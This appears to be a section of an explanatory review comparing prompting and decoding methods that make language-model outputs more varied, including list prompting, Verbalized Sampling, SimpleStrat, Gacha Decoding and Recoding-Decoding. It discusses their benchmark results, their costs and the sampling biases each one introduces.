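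The method's main drawback is that it has to start in pretraining. Applying only the post-training step to an ordinary 1B base model gave an entropy of 7.06, about 40% of the way from standard fine-tuning to the full method. Someone with an existing chatbot would have to get varied plans another way, for example by drawing them at random outside the model. Developers also have to choose tags that suit the task. Tags for places and people would help little with a mathematics problem, where the useful plan is a proof strategy.

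## Having the model list its options and drawing one at random

Someone using an already trained chatbot can still get varied plans by asking it to list candidates and then drawing one at random outside the model.

Asking for a list is different from asking the same question many times. Separate requests all start from the same prompt, so each has the same chance of returning the model's favourite answer. In a list, the model continues a text that already contains its earlier answers:

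p(*y*₁, …, *y*ₖ | *x*) = p(*y*₁ | *x*) × p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × p(*y*ₖ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ₋₁)

In the coffee example, five separate requests all returned the mugged-coffee joke 30% of the time. A list of five jokes would probably start with the same joke, but the second would probably be different, because lists rarely repeat an item. A model with a very steep distribution can therefore produce many different answers in one reply. Separate requests don't share context, however, so two lists can be nearly identical.

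### Lists with stated probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling as a remedy for typicality bias. The method is to prompt the model for several responses and a probability for each. They argue that a request for one joke collapses to the most typical joke, a request for a list to a typical list, and a request for a list with probabilities to something like the distribution the model learned in pretraining.

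The test used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers per prompt. With the list methods, the model wrote five answers per call. The table shows average embedding distance as a percentage.

| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per call | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Plain list | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

These figures are the source of Zhang and colleagues' main reported gain, 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting. A plain list without probabilities provides 59% to 89% of that gain, depending on the task.

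Human ratings give more evidence that the probabilities help, at least for stories. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), raters gave pairs of stories 2.74 for direct prompting, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for Verbalized Sampling. For jokes, the list alone produced nearly all of the improvement. The ratings covered only ten topics per task.

Verbalized Sampling also preserved more diversity than direct prompting through post-training. In Tulu 3, an open model family based on Llama 3.1 70B, the diversity of directly prompted poems fell from 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at around 30%, about two thirds of the base model's 45.4%.

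The stated probabilities are meant to match how often each answer appears in human text, so they suit a user who wants that distribution. When Claude 4 Sonnet wrote probabilities for the 50 US states, the average over ten trials was close to the states' frequencies in a pretraining corpus (a KL divergence of 0.12). Drawing from those probabilities would favour often-mentioned states. A user who wants every state to be equally likely can ignore the probabilities and draw uniformly from the list.

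### How complete one list can be

When the answers are few and well known, one list can contain nearly all of them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, asked 18 open models to list as many valid answers as possible, up to 50 per question. On 23 questions with a fixed set of answers, such as naming a country in North America, the best model found 96.9% of them. Picking a model at random for each question still gave 92.7%.

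For open-ended questions they use a measure called diversity coverage:

diversity coverage = (sum of the quality scores of the distinct answers) / (highest possible sum for that number of answers)

NoveltyBench uses a classifier to identify distinct answers and a reward model to rate their quality. Each distinct answer adds to the score according to its quality, and repeated answers add nothing. On 1,000 prompts from WildChat, the best single model, OLMo 2 1B, reached only 23.8%, though it was one of the smallest of the 18 models.

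The result reflects the measure as much as the model. Diversity coverage adds up the quality of the answers, so 40 mediocre answers can score as much as 20 good ones. In the router tests described below, the best single model gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50, with an average quality of 3.0. Choosing the best model for each prompt gave fewer distinct answers (38.8) but raised the average quality to 4.5.

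Different models did best on different prompts. Choosing the best model for every prompt would score 33.0%, but finding it by trial means running all 18. Liu and colleagues trained a router, a small network that predicts the best model from the prompt. It scored 26.3%, closing about a quarter of the gap between the best single model and 33.0%. On a second set of prompts, from NoveltyBench, the same router's 0.7-point lead over the best single model was not statistically significant, although another version of the router did significantly better.

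They also varied the number of answers per call, and asking for all of them at once produced the most diverse sets. In a new test, the classifier agreed with human labels on 88% of pairs, so a difference of two or three points in coverage deserves some caution.

### Dividing the answers first

*SimpleStrat* never asks for a list of answers. It borrows stratified sampling from opinion polling, where researchers divide a population into groups, or strata, and sample from each. The model proposes the groups itself, in three stages:

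1. The model thinks of questions that would be useful in a game of 20 Questions, because each splits the possible answers roughly in half. For US states, one question is whether the state is east of the Mississippi.
2. The model estimates the share of answers on each side of every split. The program multiplies these shares to get a probability for each combination.
3. The program draws a combination at random and adds it to the request, for example "Name a US state" that is east of the Mississippi and south of the Missouri Compromise line.

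*SimpleStrat* introduced CoverageQA, a set of questions with known answers, to test this method. A program searched Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, for combinations of properties that 20 to 40 items share, such as being a European country that uses the euro. GPT-4 then turned each combination into a question. The original version had 105 questions, with an average of 28.7 answers each.

In one hand-written question, the model has to name a Great Lake. In 100 attempts at a temperature of 1.5, GPT-4o mostly named Lake Erie, named Lake Huron once and never named Lake Ontario. With SimpleStrat, all five lakes appeared.

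Wong's doctoral thesis, *Mitigating Post-Training Effects on Generative Diversity in Language Models* (2026), gives the fullest account and uses a larger version of CoverageQA. The table shows GPT-4o's average coverage after 100 answers per question.

| Temperature | Ordinary prompt | SimpleStrat | SimpleStrat without the 20 Questions framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5% | 24.2% | 12.2% |
| 1.0 | 18.7% | 38.8% | 23.8% |
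| 1.5 | 26.8% | 46.3% | 33.0% |

The published abstract of *SimpleStrat* claims up to four times the coverage of an ordinary prompt. This matches the result at temperature 0, where the ordinary prompt gives nearly the same answer 100 times. At temperature 1, which is a fairer comparison, SimpleStrat doubles coverage. The gain is also larger than in the first version of the paper, which reported at most five points on the automatically built questions.

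Wong also put all the instructions into one prompt, so that no program made a random draw. Coverage fell to 0.2% at temperature 0 and 2.7% at temperature 1, which he takes as support for making the draw outside the model. But 0.2% is so low that the model must have given no valid answer to most questions, which suggests the prompt failed for some other reason. Gacha Decoding, discussed below, provides a cleaner test.

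SimpleStrat lowers the share of valid answers by about 10%. Multiplying the shares assumes the splits are independent, so the program can draw a combination that no answer satisfies. The model then has to break either the added condition or the original request.

Plain lists do surprisingly well on questions of this kind. Zhang and colleagues adapted CoverageQA to 40 questions with at least 20 answers each and collected 100 answers per question, in lists of 20. Coverage averaged 10% for direct prompting, 64% for plain lists and 67% for Verbalized Sampling. These results suggest trying a list first for short factual questions. They can't be used to compare lists with SimpleStrat, because the models and questions differ from Wong's.

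### Gacha Decoding

A story is too long for the model to list dozens of complete versions in one reply. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, have it list the choices behind the story instead. They named the method after vending machines that dispense a random toy. For one answer to a chat request, it works as follows:

1. The model names up to four decisions that the request leaves open, such as the setting or the narrator of a story, without making them.
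2. The model lists at least 24 options for the first decision, and a random number generator outside the model picks one, with equal chances.
3. For each later decision, the model lists options that fit the choices already made, and the generator picks again.
4. The model lists eight overall approaches that fit all the choices, and the generator picks one.
5. In a fresh conversation, the model writes the answer from the request, the choices and the approach.

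The choices form the plan *z* introduced earlier. The program builds the plan step by step, as a decoder builds a text, but it picks ideas instead of tokens and gives every listed option an equal chance. Four lists of 24 options and one of eight would allow about 2.7 million paths if the lists stayed fixed, but they also change with the earlier choices. Once the program has picked ancient Rome as the setting, the next list can include a senate conspiracy, which would be unlikely to appear in a general list of story ideas.

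#### Results with Claude Opus 4.8

The main experiment covered chat requests from InfinityChat, fiction requests from WildChat, and descriptions that an image generator turned into pictures. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, each method produced 256 answers per prompt. A judge model scored each answer's quality, and an answer counted towards diversity only if it scored above 95% of the average for direct sampling on the same prompt. For chat requests, the judge scored answers only as valid or invalid, so this threshold removed the invalid ones.

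Diversity here is the Vendi score of the answers that passed.

| Method | Chat: diversity | Chat: share that passed | Stories: diversity | Images: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gacha Decoding | 13.1 | 80% | 11.8 | 10.0 |
| Plain list | 7.9 | 89% | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Random persona | 5.5 | 94% | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 4.1 | 95% | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Random seed | 2.9 | 98% | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Direct sampling | 1.8 | 95% | 5.5 | 3.0 |

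Persona prompting tells the model to answer as a particular person, drawn at random from a large collection of descriptions.

The paper's headline figures for chat measure two different things: diversity for the same number of answers, and the number of answers needed for the same diversity. With 256 answers from each method, Gacha Decoding was 7.1 times as diverse as direct sampling, 2.4 times as diverse as persona prompting and 1.7 times as diverse as plain lists. To match the diversity of about 55 Gacha answers, plain lists needed 256, or 4.7 times as many. To match about 23 Gacha answers, persona prompting needed 256, or 11.0 times as many.

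Geng and colleagues call list prompting the "next-best method" and persona prompting the "next-best prior approach" because they treat lists as a baseline rather than as prior research. The 11.0 in the abstract is therefore the comparison with personas. The comparison with lists, 4.7, is the relevant figure for a user choosing a method, because lists were the strongest alternative on chat.

Gacha Decoding needs fewer answers than the list method but more calls to the model. Each Gacha answer takes seven calls: one to name the decisions, four to list options, one to list approaches and one to write. The 55 answers therefore take about 385 calls, while the 256 list answers came from eight calls of 32 answers each. Calls differ in length, but each Gacha answer also requires the model to write more than 100 options, most of which it discards. Gacha Decoding still takes fewer calls than personas,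 which need one call per answer (about 160 calls versus 256).

Its chat answers also failed the quality gate more often. One in five was invalid, compared with one in 20 for direct sampling. The gate keeps invalid answers from inflating the diversity score, but a user who asks for a single answer could still receive one. Stories did not have this problem. They averaged 17.3 out of 20 for quality, compared with 15.2 for direct sampling, and 98% passed the gate.

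The 256 answers could contain many more than 13 ideas, even though they scored 13.1. A set of 256 different ideas would score only about 9.6 if every pair had a similarity of 0.7, which is roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas on the same topic. Similarities also vary between embedding models, so the score is more useful for comparing methods than for counting ideas.

All the chat and story results depend on one embedding model and one judge, both from the Qwen family. For stories, the judge described eight features, including the genre, setting and narrator, and the score measured variety in those descriptions. The prompts for every method asked for variety in the same eight features. This is fair to the other methods, but it suits a method that makes each of these choices explicitly.

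#### Who rolls the dice

The team removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones matter, collecting 128 answers per prompt from Opus 4.8. With this smaller number of answers, the full method scored 10.61 on chat instead of 13.1.

| Version | Chat | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 10.61 | 10.08 |
| The model picks from its own list "at random" | 5.34 | 6.75 |
| The model names one option without a list | 5.73 | 7.50 |
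| The model lists complete plans, and the generator picks one | 7.61 | 8.20 |
| Each decision ignores the earlier ones | 7.96 | 8.40 |

Without the outside generator, Opus 4.8 still listed plenty of options, but its picks clustered around the middle of each list, and diversity on chat fell by half. This comparison separates listing options from choosing among them, which Wong's single prompt could not do. The drop came from uneven selection rather than a shortage of options.

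The other rows show that listing and conditioning each contribute too. GPT-5.5 had the same pattern, dropping from 8.24 to 3.95 on chat when it made its own choices.

If Gacha Decoding's variety comes from outside the model, it should survive greedy decoding, which turns off token sampling. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the method's diversity on chat fell only from 10.08 to 9.62 under greedy decoding. The diversity of plain lists fell from 7.62 to 4.71, because every call started from the same input and so tended to return the same list.

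Applying the same randomness to tokens doesn't work, because a random token can ruin a sentence, while a story can stay coherent when its setting is chosen at random. At a temperature of 3 with only the ten most probable tokens kept, GPT-OSS-120B scored 3.28 on chat, slightly above the 2.41 from ordinary sampling, but its score on stories fell from 5.25 to 3.07 because so many failed the quality gate.

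#### Better models, more variety

Gacha Decoding depends on the model's ability to follow instructions, which post-training improves. The team tested five Qwen 3.5 models with 2 to 35 billion parameters and ordered them by score on IFBench, a benchmark for instruction following. As instruction following improved, direct sampling tended to become less diverse on chat and images, while Gacha Decoding was the only method whose diversity rose consistently on all three tasks.

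Results from five models in one family can't establish that instruction following is the cause, because the models that follow instructions better are probably also better at most other things, including recalling more options to list. Whatever the cause, if the trend continues, listing will become more useful as models improve, while methods that depend on the token distribution will have less variety to draw on.

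#### A pilot on proteins

In a small protein-design test, GPT-5.5 wrote 1,024 descriptions of possible binders with each method. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, often as part of a drug. Another model turned each description into a design for each of eight targets, and a structure predictor estimated whether each design would bind.

Among the designs above the threshold for predicted binding, those from Gacha Decoding had the most varied structures. For PD-1, a target in cancer treatment, they included mixtures of helices and sheets, while those from lists and Verbalized Sampling had only helices. The Vendi score was based on the similarity of the predicted three-dimensional shapes, so the result depends on the predictor but not on a text embedding or a language model's judgment. No laboratory test has shown that the designs bind.

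### Why plain lists now beat Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues found that Verbalized Sampling gave more diverse outputs than plain lists on all three of their writing tasks. But in the Gacha experiments, plain lists did better on chat and images for all four of the main models. On chat with Opus 4.8, plain lists scored 7.9 and Verbalized Sampling scored 4.1.

The two papers' results conflict less than this suggests, because Zhang and colleagues tested creative writing, and Verbalized Sampling also scored higher for stories in the Gacha experiments. That lead came from the quality gate. Before the gate, lists scored 9.7 and Verbalized Sampling 8.3 for Opus 4.8, but only 19% of the list stories passed, compared with 47% of the Verbalized Sampling stories. The prompt for Verbalized Sampling asked for about 400 words per story, while the list prompt didn't specify a length, so the Verbalized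 Sampling stories may have passed more often because of the length instruction rather than the probabilities.

Geng and colleagues suggest that lists did well on chat because of their larger budget and careful tuning of the list length. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers in six lists of five, while the Gacha experiments collected 256 chat answers in eight lists of 32. Nearly all of the extra budget therefore went into longer lists, which make the model go beyond the answers it gives most often.

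This can't be the whole explanation, because Verbalized Sampling also used lists of 32 on chat for every model except Inkling, an open model that used lists of eight. The wording of the prompts may explain much of the rest. The list prompt asked for answers that were "meaningfully distinct" and covered the full range of good possibilities. The Verbalized Sampling prompt asked the model to sample at random from the full distribution, which allows similar answers if they are common. A model that followed both prompts perfectly would therefore give more varied answers to the list prompt. Nobody has yet compared lists with and without probabilities while keeping the length and the request for distinct answers the same.

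### Equal chances for options, unequal chances for answers

Drawing uniformly from the listed options makes answers in small branches come up too often, just as drawing uniformly from first tokens does. If the first decision divides ten admissible answers into a branch of two and a branch of eight, each answer in the small branch has a probability of 1/4, and each answer in the large branch has a probability of 1/16.

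The effective number of answers is 8 out of 10. This loss is small, but losses multiply across choices. If an answer combined four independent choices, each with the same loss, the effective number would fall to 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the possible answers. The most likely answers would be 256 times as likely as the rarest.

SimpleStrat corrects for this by using the model's estimates of each branch's share, which needn't be very accurate. Estimates of 0.3 and 0.7, when the true shares are 0.2 and 0.8, would still give an effective number of 9.7. Gacha Decoding doesn't weight its options, which is a flaw when a question has known answers. It is defensible for stories, because nobody can count the possible stories set in Rome, and a reader may well prefer settings to be equally common.

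A more serious bias can arise after the last draw, because if several answers are still open, the model picks among them with its usual bias. In the example, a program that chose only the branch would return each branch's most likely answer about half of the time, for an effective number close to 2. SimpleStrat has this weakness. For "Name a US state", it gave Llama 3.1 8B a much flatter distribution than the plain prompt did, but still an uneven one, with Rhode Island replacing California as the most likely answer. Across four Llama models, *SimpleStrat* reduced the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution by 0.36 on the automatically built questions, from starting values between 2.6 and 3.3.

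When all the answers would fit in one reply, the model can list them, and a program can remove duplicates and draw one with equal probability. The only remaining bias is that answers the model left out can never be drawn.

### Searches that run to thousands of answers

A historian looking for an overlooked topic may want hundreds of suggestions, but a list that a model writes in one reply becomes repetitive or poor long before it reaches that length. For such searches, *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* (Luo, King and colleagues) proposes Recoding-Decoding, which replaces the list of options with random fragments of text.

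The program puts a random common noun in front of the request, for example "Related to FOOD". It also starts each new sentence with the first three letters of a random common word, and the model has to continue from there. If the request is for a topic in world history, the noun is "food" and the letters are "Pas", the model might write "Pasta and the silk road". With "sky" and "Tib", it might suggest Tibetan sky burials. A second call corrects the grammar, which doubles the number of tokens.

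The letters probably matter a great deal, because requiring an answer to begin with them rules out most of the model's usual answers. Agrawal and Goyal only placed random words before the request, which barely changed Claude's lists. Luo and colleagues report that the noun and the letters each work alone but work best together.

In their clearest test, the researchers asked GPT-5.1 for five interesting battlefields 1,000 times. With ordinary decoding, it named only 19 different battlefields in about 5,000 answers, all in Europe and America. With Recoding-Decoding, it named 1,307, spread over most of the world.

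Some of the 1,307 unique answers may not be real battlefields. The correction step fixes only grammar, because a model that also checked facts tended to turn unusual answers back into conventional ones. The average relevance score was 0.98, compared with 1.00 for ordinary decoding. If 2% of the 5,000 answers were irrelevant and all of those were different, they would make up about 8% of the unique answers.

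The advantage also held on 50 brainstorming topics with 1,000 requests each. Luo and colleagues grouped similar answers by their embeddings and found that Recoding-Decoding covered almost all the groups that ordinary decoding reached, while ordinary decoding covered only 30% to 40% of the groups that Recoding-Decoding reached. On some topics, such as advertising campaigns, new groups were still appearing at a nearly constant rate after 1,000 requests. The rate had slowed on fashion accessories, as expected for a topic with fewer possible answers. In shorter tests, Recoding-Decoding also found more groups than a version of ordinary decoding that kept the earlier answers in the conversation.

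Recoding-Decoding's lead over Verbalized Sampling is smaller for small sets of answers. With five answers to each of NoveltyBench's 100 prompts, all five fell into different groups for 95% of prompts with Recoding-Decoding, 85% with Verbalized Sampling and 15% with ordinary decoding. The figure for human writers was 82%.
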